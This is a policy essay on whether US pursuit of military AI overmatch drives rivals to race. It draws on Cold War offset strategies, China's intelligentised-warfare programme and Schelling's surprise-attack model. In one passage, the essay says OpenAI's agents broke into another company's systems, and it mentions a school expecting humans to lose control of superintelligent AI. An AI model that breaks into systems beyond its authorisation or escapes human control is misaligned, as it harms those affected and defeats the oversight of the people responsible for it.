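Scharre still thinks the United States should compete. He wants tighter controls on chip exports and a military that adopts new tools faster, to keep "a small lead in what will be a constant race", which is a much more modest aim than overmatch.

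### Could a lead of months be decisive?

Some AI researchers and executives think a lead of months will be enough to gain lasting military superiority. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) calls this the dominance doctrine and reconstructs it from its supporters' statements. In this doctrine, AI systems eventually do most of the work of improving AI. Progress then speeds up so much that the leader pulls further ahead and uses its AI to develop weapons and cyberattacks that can easily disable any rival. Writers on the subject call this position a "decisive strategic advantage". Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose proposal for a "healthy lead" critics attacked, wrote that "a lead of mere months could be decisive".

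The mathematics behind this is sound within its limits. A fixed delay may matter little or be overwhelming, depending on how fast AI capability grows. Suppose one country is always six months behind another. If AI capability doubles every seven months, the leader is about 1.8 times as capable. If it doubles every month, the leader is 64 times as capable.

The first step became easier to believe in 2026, because AI now writes most of the leading companies' code and does a growing share of their research. The gap in computing power also supports this argument, since a country with more chips could run more artificial researchers. If a company kept its best models to itself, rivals could not train their own models on its models' answers.

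The argument that better AI would let a state disarm its rival is much weaker. An AI system might design a superior drone in a week, but the state would still have to build factories and obtain batteries. A new model could make an immediate difference only in weapons that already existed in large numbers, which is one argument for buying drones before the better AI arrives. Cyberattacks do not require new factories, so a lead of months could plausibly matter a great deal there. However, an attack meant to disarm a nuclear power would have to work almost perfectly the first time, because disabling 99 per cent of 200 missile launchers would still leave two in working order.

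The doctrine also assumes that the leading country can control the AI it has built, which is hard to take for granted after OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems. Amadori and colleagues describe two rival schools of thought. One expects people to lose control of superintelligent AI, whichever country builds it, and the other does not expect any one country to prevail over the rest through AI.

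If the dominance doctrine is right, the decisive models would be the ones that companies had not yet released. The Pentagon's plans fit poorly with this, because Hegseth's rule gives the military new models within 30 days of their public release. Elbaum proposes placing Pentagon liaisons in the leading AI companies and giving the military a period of exclusive access to important new models. That would lengthen the American lead, but China would also have to guess about models that nobody outside the United States had been able to test.

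## How the Soviet Union answered the first two offset strategies

Twice during the Cold War, the United States tried to make up for the Soviet Union's larger army with better technology, an approach strategists call an offset strategy. The first relied on nuclear weapons, and the second on radar, computers and guided weapons. In 2014 the Pentagon began a Third Offset, which White's *Closer Than You Think* describes as a plan to overcome rivals' parity and the decline of American technological superiority. The two Cold War cases are a useful test of counter-racing because both are over, and former Soviet officials have explained what they thought at the time.

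### Nuclear weapons in place of divisions

When Dwight Eisenhower became president in 1953, he wanted to contain the Soviet Union without ruining the American economy. NSC 162/2 (National Security Council, 1953), the basis of his New Look defence policy, stated both aims at the start. The council estimated that Moscow was spending about a sixth of its national output on its military, and believed that a full-scale Soviet attack would overrun a considerable part of Western Europe. Matching the Soviet army division for division would have been extremely expensive.

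Nuclear weapons were cheaper, so the National Security Council emphasized being able to inflict "massive retaliatory damage". The record of its discussion lists the "normalization of atomic weapons" among the policy's main points, which meant treating them more like other munitions.

The National Security Council did not expect this advantage to last. It wrote that once both countries had "atomic plenty", each could devastate the other and neither could prevent retaliation. The result might be a stalemate in which American threats did less to deter small attacks. According to its *Guidelines Under NSC 162/2 for FY 1956*, officials had to raise their estimates of Soviet nuclear capability within a year. By December 1954, a draft replacement policy, *Basic National Security Policy*, described Soviet progress toward "nuclear plenty" as part of the greatest peril the United States had ever faced.

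The American nuclear stockpile grew from a little over 1,000 warheads in 1953 to more than 18,000 in 1960, while the Soviet stockpile grew from roughly 100 to 1,600. The Soviet Union then caught up in intercontinental missiles. It had a few dozen during the Cuban crisis of October 1962, passed the American total of 1,054 around 1970, and had about 1,600 when the two countries froze the number of their launchers in 1972. In 1970 the United States still had more than twice as many warheads, but by then each side could destroy the other after absorbing an attack.

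### How much of the build-up was a reaction?

The Soviet nuclear programme was older than the New Look. Soviet scientists tested an atomic bomb in 1949 and a thermonuclear device in August 1953, two months before Eisenhower approved NSC 162/2, the document that set out the New Look. They were responding to the American bomb of 1945, but not to Eisenhower's decision to rely on nuclear weapons.

Nikita Khrushchev had his own reasons to prefer missiles to soldiers. By his own figures, he cut the Soviet armed forces from about 5.8 million in 1955 to 3.6 million in 1960. Leese (2023), in *The Cold War Computer Arms Race*, links the cuts to the need to save money and notes that Khrushchev increased production of new technologies at the same time. Eisenhower had made much the same choice, so the two arsenals might have come to look alike even if neither government had copied the other.

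The Cuban crisis is the best-known rival explanation. After Khrushchev withdrew his missiles from Cuba, the Soviet diplomat Vasily Kuznetsov told an American negotiator that the United States would never be able to do this to his country again. The dates partly support this explanation. Moscow approved the SS-11, which became its most numerous intercontinental missile, in March 1963, but it had approved the larger SS-9 six months before the crisis. The American lead also contributed to the crisis itself, since Khrushchev had sent the missiles partly because he had so few that could reach the United States from Soviet territory.

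The most direct evidence about Soviet motives comes from interviews by the Pentagon contractor BDM with former Soviet officers, analysts and weapons specialists. *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009) presents the resulting study, which covers 1965 to 1985. Nearly all the interviewees said they had believed the United States was preparing for a first strike. The Soviet Union sought more missiles than the United States because Soviet leaders thought Washington wanted to keep its lead, and they still felt insecure once they had more.

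Soviet commanders feared an American first strike partly because they misread the design of American missile silos. Satellite photographs showed that the silos had relatively poor overhead protection and stood close together. A missile that cannot survive an attack is useful mainly to the side that fires first, so the Soviet high command concluded that these were first-strike weapons. The fear had some basis, because American war plans did include an option to strike first if intelligence showed that a Soviet attack was coming. Still, the silo design may have been the result of economy or carelessness rather than an aggressive plan.

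The same interviews contain evidence for bureaucratic momentum. Interviewees said the defence industry delivered more weapons than the armed forces had asked for, and some they did not want. Rival design bureaus produced different missiles for the same mission. When some officials proposed cuts, industry officials objected that people would lose their jobs. Andrew Marshall, the Pentagon official who had sponsored the study, was not entirely persuaded that industrialists had so much influence over the size of the missile force. The officers interviewed also had an interest in blaming somebody else for the waste.

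Doctrine also contributed to the build-up, since Soviet ideology held that capitalist states were inherently aggressive, whatever weapons they bought. Part of the build-up was aimed at China rather than the West. According to the CIA's *Intelligence Assessment Prepared in the Central Intelligence Agency*, written in the late 1970s, forces along the Chinese border accounted for a little over 10 per cent of Soviet defence spending, and their share was growing.

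Some American analysts deny that the Soviet Union was reacting to the United States at all. The National Institute for Public Policy (2021), a think tank that favours a strong nuclear force, argues that American restraint did not produce Soviet restraint. In the 1960s and 1970s, opponents of missile defence had promised that the Soviet Union would stop adding missiles if the United States did not build defences. The American missile total stayed at 1,054 from 1967, while the Soviet total kept rising. However, the United States began putting several warheads on each missile in 1970, so a Soviet planner who counted warheads saw little restraint.

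Wohlstetter (1974) disputed the other half of the theory, which held that frightened Americans exaggerated the Soviet threat and then built too much. He compared 51 forecasts by American defence secretaries with what the Soviet Union later deployed. In 49 cases the Soviet total exceeded the middle of the forecast range, and in 42 it exceeded the top. This is strong evidence that American officials underestimated Soviet deployments in the 1960s, although they had made the opposite mistake in the late 1950s, when they feared a "missile gap" that did not exist.

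The American lead seems to explain why Moscow was so determined to catch up, and the defence industry helps to explain why it built so many missiles. The continued growth after 1970 fits either explanation, since officials who expected a first strike would not have felt safe at parity. The reports of unwanted weapons are stronger evidence of the industry's influence, because fear of the United States cannot explain why factories supplied missiles that the armed forces had not requested.

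### The second offset

Soviet nuclear parity made NATO's nuclear threats less believable. *Transformation and Transition* (Van Atta, Cook and colleagues, 2003) explains that by the 1970s it was hard to imagine European governments agreeing to use tactical nuclear weapons early enough to stop an invasion. Meanwhile, the Soviet Union and its Warsaw Pact allies were getting better tanks, artillery and aircraft.

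The Soviet army had also reorganised to fight under nuclear attack. Dima Adamsky, a scholar of military innovation, describes in *The Soviet Military-Technical Revolution* how Soviet commanders spread their forces out in successive waves, or echelons, far behind the front, so that one bomb could not destroy too many of them. When the offensive began, the waves would close up against NATO's troops, where NATO could not use nuclear weapons without hitting its own side. This countered the first offset, but the waves still travelling to the front became the main target of the second.

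Between 1973 and 1975, two Pentagon agencies, DARPA and the Defense Nuclear Agency, sponsored a research programme to find alternatives to early nuclear use. Its panels, one of them led by Wohlstetter, concluded that conventional weapons could replace nuclear ones for some tasks if they were accurate enough to land almost exactly on target. Harold Brown, who became Secretary of Defense in 1977, and William Perry, his head of research and engineering, built a strategy on this idea. Perry told Congress in 1978 that precision weapons would help "offset the numerical superiority we face" without the United States having to compete "tank for tank". He wanted the military to be able to see every important target on the battlefield, hit any target it could see, and destroy any target it could hit.

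Perry's strategy also produced the F-117 stealth aircraft. But the programme that most resembles today's battle management systems was Assault Breaker, which DARPA began in 1978 to test whether existing technologies could work together. It was meant to destroy a column of tanks far behind the front in five steps:

1. An aircraft on NATO's side of the front used a radar called Pave Mover to pick out moving vehicles.
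2. A ground station combined the radar data with other intelligence and chose a target, quickly, because the tanks would not stay where they were.
3. A missile flew towards the column on its own guidance system. The radar followed both the missile and the tanks and sent corrections, a method that engineers borrowed from air defence.
4. Over the column, the missile released a group of small guided weapons, or submunitions, in a pattern that matched the spread of the tanks.
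5. Each submunition searched for a tank with its own sensor and attacked without further instructions.

DARPA tried two kinds of submunition. One glided over the ground, scanned a strip 500 to 1,000 metres wide for engine heat, and dived into the tank. The other, called Skeet, fired a metal penetrator from about 100 metres away. Weapons of Skeet's type cost a fifth to a tenth as much, but the gliding kind could search an area about 50 times as large.

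The tests ran until late 1982. Engineers began with captive tests and free falls, and abandoned a version with a millimetre-wave radar after it failed. DARPA had planned to finish with shots at moving tanks, guided by the airborne Pave Mover radar, but the final tests at White Sands in New Mexico used a ground radar and stationary tanks. Several shots failed and Skeet hit nothing, but in the last test five of the gliding submunitions directly hit five different tanks.

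Van Atta and colleagues consider this enough to prove the concept, but it did not prove that the system would work in a war. DARPA's director, Robert Fossum, had worried from the beginning that it was "fragile", because so many links had to survive in combat. The services never adopted Assault Breaker as a whole. The Army would have had to rely on Air Force radar, and the system competed for money with new tanks and fighters. But the radar became part of JSTARS, an aircraft that was still in development when the military used it in the 1991 Gulf War.

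### How Soviet officers read it

Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, chief of the Soviet General Staff from 1977, argued that warfare was going through its third revolution of the century, after mechanisation in the 1920s and nuclear weapons in the 1950s. In 1984 he said that the new technologies would make conventional weapons at least ten times as destructive, bringing them "closer, so to speak, to weapons of mass destruction in terms of ..." (translation quoted by CSBA, a Washington defence think tank).

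The General Staff responded with the "reconnaissance-strike complex", which would join sensors, long-range precision weapons and automated command in one system. Soviet theorists had noticed that mobile targets had to be attacked soon after they were detected, so they wanted to link these parts in advance.

Adamsky found that Soviet theorists understood the change in warfare earlier and more deeply than the Americans who were building the weapons. American commanders mostly saw deep strikes as a way to hit the second wave of an invasion, while Soviet officers saw a break with all earlier methods of war. The Hudson Institute's *Impact of the RMA on Russian Military Affairs* makes a slightly weaker claim, that the Soviet military was "perhaps" first to argue that a revolution was under way. American analysts later studied the Soviet writings and borrowed ideas from them under the name "revolution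 in military affairs".

Soviet theory was partly a response to American weapons and partly a product of the Soviet habit of forecasting future war. According to Adamsky, Soviet theorists began debating the effects of microelectronics and lasers in the mid-1970s, before the US Army and NATO had settled on deep-strike doctrines. From 1978, articles about American weapons filled their journals and gave the theory much of its detail.

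Soviet analysts who followed the Assault Breaker tests also gave the US military far more credit than it deserved, according to American sources on the events Adamsky describes from the Soviet side. A Soviet military dictionary called the reconnaissance-strike complex a "foreign term", while American specialists thought it was purely Soviet. Moscow was preparing for a system that the United States had tested but never adopted.

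The quickest counter used equipment the Soviet army already had. The General Staff planned to send "operational manoeuvre groups" of armoured divisions through NATO's lines at the start of a war to attack headquarters, precision weapons and tactical nuclear weapons in the rear. This would also move some of its armour out of the later waves, which American missiles could hit on the road. Soviet forces first practised these attacks in the Zapad-81 exercise, and in Zapad-83 they trained for a war in which both sides had precision weapons. The groups would have made the first hours of a war more violent and given NATO less time to decide what to do.

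From 1984 the Soviet military also held large exercises in strategic defence. Defence had become more attractive because precision weapons let a defender hit an attacker long before it reached the front. Soviet theorists recognised that such a defence was almost indistinguishable from an offensive, the condition in which Jervis expected peaceful states to alarm one another.

### Why Moscow did not match it

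If the Soviet Union had answered the second offset as it did the first, its weapons purchases should have risen sharply after 1978. American intelligence found no such rise at first, although its two main agencies later disagreed. The table gives the estimates reported in two Los Angeles Times articles, *Soviet Arms Growth Slows* and *Soviets Must Do More to Reach Arms Cut Goal, U.S. Says*. DIA is the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency.

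| Soviet spending | Period | Estimated annual growth |
|---|---|---|
| All defence | Decade before 1974 | About 4 per cent |
| All defence | 1974 to 1985 | About 2 per cent |
| Weapons procurement | 1975 to 1981 | About 1 per cent |
| Weapons procurement | 1982 to 1984 | CIA: about 1 per cent; DIA: 3 to 4 per cent |
| All defence | 1988 | About 3 per cent |

American procurement grew by 13 per cent a year from 1981 to 1985, according to a congressional staff member. Over four years, that rate would raise American procurement by 63 per cent, while the DIA's higher rate would raise Soviet procurement by no more than 17 per cent.

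The slowdown began before Brown and Perry took office, so their strategy cannot have caused it. Robert Gates, the CIA's deputy director, suggested that Soviet leaders in the mid-1970s may have thought the threat was manageable and their purchases were sufficient. *CIA Study Shows 2% Rise in Soviet Military Budget* reports that Caspar Weinberger, Reagan's Secretary of Defense, dismissed the slowdown in an earlier estimate as a temporary pause between generations of weapons. The Heritage Foundation (1983) argued that the Soviet Union was buying more slowly because its weapons had become more expensive and complex. That may be true, but it would mean the Soviet Union was paying more for each weapon without making much extra effort.

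By the end of Leonid Brezhnev's rule in 1982, Adamsky reports, the General Staff was warning that the United States might pull ahead. It asked for a larger budget and more control over industry, but got neither. Its chief, Nikolai Ogarkov, quarrelled with the defence minister, Dmitri Ustinov, over procurement, Afghanistan and much else, and lost his post in September 1984. Mikhail Gorbachev, who took power in 1985, preferred a defensive posture and economic reform.

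The economy set a harder limit on the Soviet response. American intelligence estimated that the military's share of Soviet national output rose from 12–14 per cent in the early 1970s to 15–17 per cent in the early 1980s. The CIA calculated that military procurement took more than a quarter of all machinery production, and that the burden was heaviest in electronics, precision tools and high-quality metals. The Soviet Union needed these same goods to modernise the factories that would make better weapons.

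Computers were the worst bottleneck. The Soviet plan of 1970 called for a 260 per cent increase in production, which Leese says the industry could never have achieved. The industry copied IBM's designs, and the government bought Western machines and stole what it could not buy. This saved time but led the Soviet Union to abandon most of its own computer development. Western governments restricted exports of more than 500 items. Britain and others often asked for exceptions, but the controls still kept the Soviet Union behind.

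Ogarkov seems to have understood how deep the problem went. In 1983 he reportedly told Leslie Gelb, a former American official, that the Soviet Union would "never be able to catch up with you in modern arms" without an economic revolution, and wondered whether that was possible without a political revolution. Gelb published the conversation nine years later, after the Soviet collapse, so he may have remembered it as neater than it was. But his account agrees with Ogarkov's writing from the mid-1980s, which complained that the new weapons were not available in sufficient quantity.

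Leese takes the computer race as evidence that the United States can deter China and Russia with a similar campaign. Supporters of overmatch can point out that in the 1980s the Soviet Union saw the American lead, feared it and still failed to match it. But this failure did not calm Soviet leaders, whose intelligence services were running Operation RYAN in the same years to detect preparations for a Western nuclear attack.

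### What carries over to AI

The Soviet Union's counter-racing took a different form in each case. Against the first offset, it matched the American weapon at great cost, building more missiles than its own forces wanted, and also countered the weapon cheaply by spreading out its army. Against the second, it copied the idea, changed its tactics and ran large exercises, but could not build the system in quantity. An analyst who looked only at procurement would see a strong reaction to the first offset and almost none to the second, and would miss the tactical changes that mattered most to NATO's commanders.

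Both cases involve the same two countries, and the first helped cause the second, because Soviet nuclear parity left NATO needing better conventional weapons. They are therefore closer to one long case than to two independent ones, and they cannot show how often a state that seeks superiority provokes its rival.

China differs from the Soviet Union most in its access to computing and commercial technology, which decided the second case. Some offices in Ogarkov's defence ministry had no computer, whereas the Chinese military could get much of an AI-enabled reconnaissance-strike complex from China's commercial drone and AI companies. Advanced chips are the main exception. American controls on them resemble the Cold War embargo on computers, but China is trying to make its own, while the Soviet Union largely gave up.

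The Soviet overestimate of Assault Breaker may apply better to China today, since it did not depend on the Soviet economy. Soviet analysts had test reports, Western journals and NATO exercises to study, and still concluded that the Americans had a working system when they did not. Chinese analysts have even less evidence about American AI. In the 1980s such a mistake mostly affected Soviet plans and exercises, because Moscow could not afford much else, but China could afford to build weapons in response.

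## How far American military AI has driven China's programme

The Third Offset is the best case for testing whether China builds military AI because the United States does. The Pentagon announced it on a known date, and within a year its leaders had put AI at the centre of it. If China was counter-racing, its plans should have changed afterwards in ways that its other motives do not explain.

### Human-machine teaming

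On 15 November 2014, US Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel sent Pentagon staff a memorandum creating a Defense Innovation Initiative. In a speech the same day, he said he expected it to become a "game-changing third 'offset' strategy". *A History of the Third Offset, 2014–2018* (Gentile, Shurkin et al., RAND, 2021) credits much of the thinking to Hagel's deputy, Robert Work. While the United States fought in Iraq and Afghanistan, China and Russia had acquired accurate long-range missiles and strong air defences. American forces might now have to cross an ocean and fight an enemy whose missiles were as accurate and as numerous as their own.

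Hagel named no particular technology in the speech. Work settled on AI after a study by the Defense Science Board, whose members believed, though they could not prove it, that AI had reached a turning point. Work (2015), in *Remarks by Defense Deputy Secretary Robert Work*, listed what he wanted to build:

- machines that learn to handle threats too fast for people, such as cyberattacks
- software that helps commanders decide
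- wearable electronics for soldiers
- crewed and uncrewed vehicles that fight together
- weapons that keep working when an enemy jams or hacks them

Work called the whole idea "human-machine collaboration and combat teaming" and illustrated it with an attack on a group of warships. Seven missiles fly towards the ships, and one climbs to observe the defences. If it detects something not in its library, it reports this over the network. A learning machine proposes an answer, the commander decides what to change, and the next seven missiles fly with altered software.

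### Why the Pentagon announced it

A secret weapon cannot deter anyone, so Work wanted to show some of what the Pentagon had. He said deterrence needed "technological overmatch", units and tactics that could exploit it, and demonstrations to persuade an enemy that an attack would fail. The Pentagon would "reveal to deter and conceal for warfighting advantage", leaving competitors to wonder what else it had. William Roper, who ran the office that found new uses for existing weapons, also wanted to balance what the military showed against what it kept back for "warfighting overmatch" (Air University's *DoD Strategic Capabilities Office Is Near-Term Part of Third Offset*).

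Work's precedent for the Third Offset was Assault Breaker. He said its tests "really shook them up" in Moscow. Soviet officers had mistaken the programme for a working system. The Third Offset was also mostly an idea in 2015, when Work told his audience to expect about $12 billion to $15 billion in the next budget for wargames, experiments and demonstrations.

Robert Work also had to persuade Congress to pay for the plan, technology companies to help, and the many officers who suspected that it was another passing fashion. Gentile and colleagues describe how he and his team used the history of the first two offsets to win support inside the Pentagon. The message Chinese readers saw was therefore meant to win over American officials as well as to warn China.

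A military sometimes reveals a weapon to provoke a rival's reaction. An article in War on the Rocks cites American bombers, which exploited the Soviet military's preference for spending on air defence. Robert Work at least accepted that rivals would react. "If people are chasing our exhaust, that's okay with me," he said, provided that the United States stayed in front. According to the U.S. Department of Defense transcript *Reagan Defense Forum*, he even hoped that adopting American methods would force an authoritarian rival to change its army, and eventually its society, in ways that made war less likely.

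Work saw the weakness in the comparison with the Cold War. In the 1970s, he said, American planners knew that the Soviet Union could not follow them into advanced electronics. Planners later could not assume the same about China, because companies were developing AI for a commercial market open to everyone.

### AlphaGo and the origins of intelligentised warfare

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at Go, an ancient Chinese board game. It beat China's Ke Jie in May 2017, and Chinese censors forbade websites to stream that match live. Kania (2017) reports in *AlphaGo and Beyond* that the first victory led to high-level seminars in the People's Liberation Army (PLA). Chinese strategists thought the victory showed that AI could do the kind of complex planning that war requires.

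In August 2016, the Central Military Commission's Joint Staff Department cited AlphaGo as proof of AI's potential in command and wargaming. Chinese strategists may have read too much into AlphaGo, because commanders lack the complete view that Go players have of the board.

The idea of intelligentised warfare slightly predated the match, as the PLA's newspaper had published an article about an "intelligentised" military revolution in January 2016. Kania (2017), in *Battlefield Singularity*, traces the idea partly to the PLA's earlier failure to keep up when computers and networks changed warfare. PLA officers feared another "generational gap" with the American military.

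The PLA's own modernisation also created a need for AI. Major General Wang Kebin described three stages, in which the military digitises its information, connects its systems, and then makes them intelligent. By the time the PLA had connected many of its sensors, it had more data than it could process effectively. It would have wanted AI for this reason even if the Pentagon had not announced an offset strategy.

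The government's New Generation AI Development Plan followed in July 2017. It aimed for China to lead the world in AI by 2030, with an industry worth 1 trillion yuan, or about $150 billion. Most of the plan was civilian, but it also covered military command, wargaming and equipment. Some analysts found the plan strikingly similar to two reports on AI that the White House had published in October 2016. In October 2017 Xi Jinping told the Communist Party congress to "accelerate the development of military intelligentization", which made the idea official policy.

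AlphaGo is weak evidence for the claim that American overmatch drove China's military AI programme. DeepMind was a London company owned by Google, and its program would have beaten Lee Sedol even if Hagel had never made his speech. In a later essay for the Hoover Institution, Kania says that worry about the superiority of "Western" AI contributed to the Chinese government's strong support for the technology. A country can react this way to being behind even if nobody is trying to dominate it.

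### What Chinese specialists wrote

The most systematic evidence about Chinese thinking comes from a Lancaster University study, *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI*. It covers all 140 articles in CNKI, China's largest academic database, that had both "intelligent" and "military" in their titles. They were published between 1988 and 2022 and contain more than 800,000 Chinese characters. The study combined a reading of every article with software that counted words and recorded which ones appeared next to "USA". The articles' authors were mainly officers, defence engineers, policy analysts and academics, most of them at military institutes, universities and companies.

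The first article, from 1988, was about AI systems that support decisions. Its author, Qian Xiaojiang, thought rapid American progress should give China "some sense of urgency". The subject then attracted little interest until 2015 and 2016, when the number of articles began to rise quickly.

Ninety of the 140 articles, or 64 per cent, mention the United States. Its name is among the 20 most frequent words in the collection and appears more often than the names of all other countries combined. Chinese specialists also studied Russia, Japan, Israel and several European countries, and some thought China was behind Israel and Russia, as well as the United States, in putting military AI to practical use.

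The study concludes that the United States is China's benchmark, its model and its main source of anxiety. Chinese authors measured their progress against American programmes and recommended American ideas, such as drone swarms and "distributed operations". Their anxiety is clearest in a 2016 article by Hu Xiaofeng of the PLA's National Defence University. Hu thought China could catch up gradually in mechanisation and information technology, but that AI was different because "war may not give you time to catch up".

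Wang Li, of the state-owned China Electronics Technology Group, came closest to describing counter-racing outright. In 2017 Wang wrote that the United States had released the Third Offset to "widen the gap with potential opponents", and that China "urgently needs to catch up". But Wang's employer was testing drone swarms at the time and stood to gain if the PLA felt threatened.

Few authors urged caution, but Li Hao and Du Yanbo warned in 2022 that adopting AI on the basis of vague hopes could cause "inefficiency, confusion, and disorder" in the PLA.

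These articles are public and, according to the study, do not represent the military's official position. Specialists who write about military AI tend to believe in it. The search also missed articles with other words in their titles, such as "unmanned". More seriously, the study does not compare AI with other subjects. Kania describes a Chinese habit of "learning without fighting", in which the PLA makes up for its lack of recent combat by studying other armies, above all the American one. If two-thirds of Chinese articles on tanks or logistics also mention the United States, the 64 per cent figure is weak evidence of anything specific to AI.

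The study also goes beyond its evidence in concluding that these anxieties have led both countries to invest more. Word counts can show what worried Chinese specialists, but not which programmes received money as a result.

Kania and the Lancaster study differ on China's aim. Kania argued in 2017 that the PLA wanted to overtake the United States, not just match it. She quotes Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, who directed the Central Military Commission's science and technology work: "Whoever doesn't disrupt will be disrupted!" The Lancaster study found that most of the discussion was about narrowing the gap. The difference may lie in who was speaking, since a general promoting a new policy has reason to sound more ambitious than an engineer writing for a journal. China's aim matters here because fear alone could explain a wish to catch up, while a wish to overtake suggests that China has ambitions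 of its own.

### Older and domestic causes

China had reasons to modernise long before Hagel's speech. In 1991 American precision weapons helped defeat a large Iraqi army with much Soviet and Chinese equipment. In 1996 the United States sent two aircraft carrier groups towards Taiwan after China fired missiles into nearby waters. In 1999 an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people. The US government called the bombing a mistake, but many in China did not believe that. The Chinese government also wanted an AI industry for economic reasons, and the PLA had to prepare for a war over Taiwan.

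Each explanation leads to different expectations.

| Explanation | When the effort should speed up | What China should buy |
|---|---|---|
| American military AI | After November 2014 | Versions of American AI systems, and ways to jam or deceive them |
| Gulf War, 1991 | From the early 1990s | Precision weapons, sensors and networks |
| Taiwan crisis, 1996 | From the late 1990s | Weapons against aircraft carriers |
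| Belgrade bombing, 1999 | From 1999 | Weapons that exploit American weaknesses |
| Industrial aims | With economic plans and commercial advances | Technology with civilian uses, such as drones and image recognition |
| Planning for Taiwan | As the PLA's own deadlines approach | Whatever helps a landing or blockade, or keeps American forces away |

The timing is consistent with several explanations. Chinese interest in military AI rose just after the Third Offset, but commercial AI was improving quickly in the same years and the Chinese government was writing industrial plans. It included robotics in Made in China 2025, released in May 2015, and issued a three-year AI plan in May 2016, both before the White House reports that the 2017 plan resembled. The head of Baidu, the Chinese internet company, had been calling for a national "China Brain" project since 2015. By 2014 China was already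 publishing more deep learning papers than the United States.

Xi's interest in new military technology also came before the Third Offset. He called for military innovation on 30 August 2014, eleven weeks before Hagel announced the strategy, so the announcement cannot have been the starting point. American influence is still possible, because Work had co-written a public report on war in "the Robotic Age" that January. Chinese government support for AI research goes back further still, to a national technology programme of the late 1980s.

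China's announced military budget shows no general acceleration either. Its growth slowed from about 12 per cent in 2014 to less than 8 per cent in 2016, although AI was too small a part of the budget for the total to indicate much about AI spending.

China's choice of AI weapons seems to reflect fears that predate American military AI. Since the 1990s the PLA has sought "trump card" weapons, which Jiang Zemin, China's leader at the time, described as those "the enemy is most fearful of". Kania reports that an exhibit on future warfare in China's Military Museum shows a drone swarm attacking an aircraft carrier. The PLA has worried about carriers since at least 1996, so in this case AI gave it a new way to do something it already wanted to do.

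The three events of the 1990s are evidence against the Third Offset as the origin of China's programme, but they do not show that the United States had no part in it. In each, China saw what American forces could do and had no good response. Critics of overmatch can fairly say that American superiority provoked China long before it involved AI. China would probably keep reacting even if the Pentagon gave up its AI plans but kept its carriers.

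### American officials make the same argument

Robert Work justified the Third Offset by pointing to China. "We know that China is investing heavily in robotics and autonomy," he said in December 2015, 19 months before China published its national AI plan. Ashton Carter, a senior Pentagon official, had created an office in 2012 specifically to counter new Chinese weapons. Gentile and colleagues record this as American planners' belief and do not examine whether American intelligence agreed.

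China's 2017 plan then added to American worries. In the Hoover essay, Kania says that concern about China's rise in AI influenced calls for an American strategy, and President Trump launched an AI initiative in February 2019. The pattern continued in 2026, when the Pentagon reportedly wanted AI tools to look for weaknesses in Chinese power grids. In *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the U.S. Using AI to Empower Cyberattacks* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026), a questioner quotes a person familiar with the Pentagon's thinking who called the tools "a response to what's coming out of China".

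Which side started the competition therefore depends on how far back one looks. An American can point to the missiles China built to keep American carriers away, while a Chinese officer can point to the carriers. Work told the Reagan forum that he looked at rivals' capabilities, "not intentions". A Chinese planner who did the same would ignore his assurances that the Third Offset was purely for deterrence. This is the security dilemma Jervis described, although officials on both sides also had budgets to defend.

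### Reactions to the 2026 strategy

China's public response to the new American policy has so far been verbal. On 29 January 2026 the defence ministry's spokesman, Jiang Bin, responded to the National Defense Strategy, a broader document than Hegseth's memorandum on AI. He said that any attempt to contain China would fail, but also that China wanted stable relations (CGTN's *China's Defense Ministry says attempts to contain China will fail* (2026)). He urged Washington to stop exaggerating a "China military threat" (Xinhua's *US urged to take objective, rational perception of China* (2026)).

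Jiang came closer to addressing Hegseth's memorandum on 11 March, when a journalist asked about the Pentagon's demand that companies allow unrestricted use of their AI. He said people must control all AI weapons, according to Xinhua's *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications* (2026). MLex (2026) reports that he also opposed using AI to pursue "absolute military superiority", a complaint Chinese diplomats had already made in 2021.

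Neither statement announced a new programme, a larger budget or a change in the rules for using AI weapons. This is weak evidence that China is not reacting, because China publishes little about such decisions and new weapons take years to appear. If Hegseth's strategy has changed what China buys, the change is more likely to show in military tenders from 2027 onwards than in press conferences.

### What American policy explains

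American military AI does not explain why China's programme exists. China was funding AI research in the 1980s and had strong commercial reasons to continue. It would also want better drones and targeting software for a war over Taiwan, whatever the United States built.

American military AI probably explains some of the pace of China's programme. Chinese specialists cited the Third Offset as a reason to hurry, and the timing of their growing interest fits that explanation. But AlphaGo and China's own industrial plans came at almost the same time, and nobody has separated their effects from those of the Third Offset. The evidence supports the claim that the Third Offset added urgency, but it is too weak to estimate how much.

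The evidence of American influence is strongest for the direction of China's research. In 2015 Work described two American research programmes for aircraft that would learn to counter an unfamiliar radar or radio signal during a mission, without waiting for engineers at home. Chinese researchers took up this field, cognitive electronic warfare, and Kania attributes their interest partly to concern about American efforts. This reaction is narrower than a general arms race, and it resembles the Soviet General Staff's response to Assault Breaker, which was to borrow the American idea and look for ways to defeat it.

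## When a military lead gives either side a reason to strike first

A rival that responds to an American lead by building weapons needs years to do so, and both governments can change course in that time. A government that fears a surprise attack may have only minutes to decide what to do. Weakness alone is a poor reason to attack, since the weaker state will probably lose. But a state has a reason to strike first when waiting looks even worse than fighting, and a military lead can make waiting look worse to either side.

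### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

The economist Thomas Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, asked whether two rational governments could end up in a war that neither wanted because each feared that the other would attack out of fear. He compared them to a householder who comes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both might prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to.

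Let *P* be the value of peace to a government, *F* the value of striking first and *S* the value of being struck. If *q* is the chance that the rival attacks, waiting is worth (1 − *q*)*P* + *qS*. Striking is better when

*q* > (*P* − *F*) / (*P* − *S*)

Suppose a government values peace at 0, striking first at −40 and being struck at −100. It strikes only if it puts the chance of an attack above 40/100, or 40 per cent. If the rival then acquires better weapons that lower the value of being struck to −160, the threshold falls to 40/160, or 25 per cent. This happens even though the government has become no more aggressive, and the rival may have no plan to attack.

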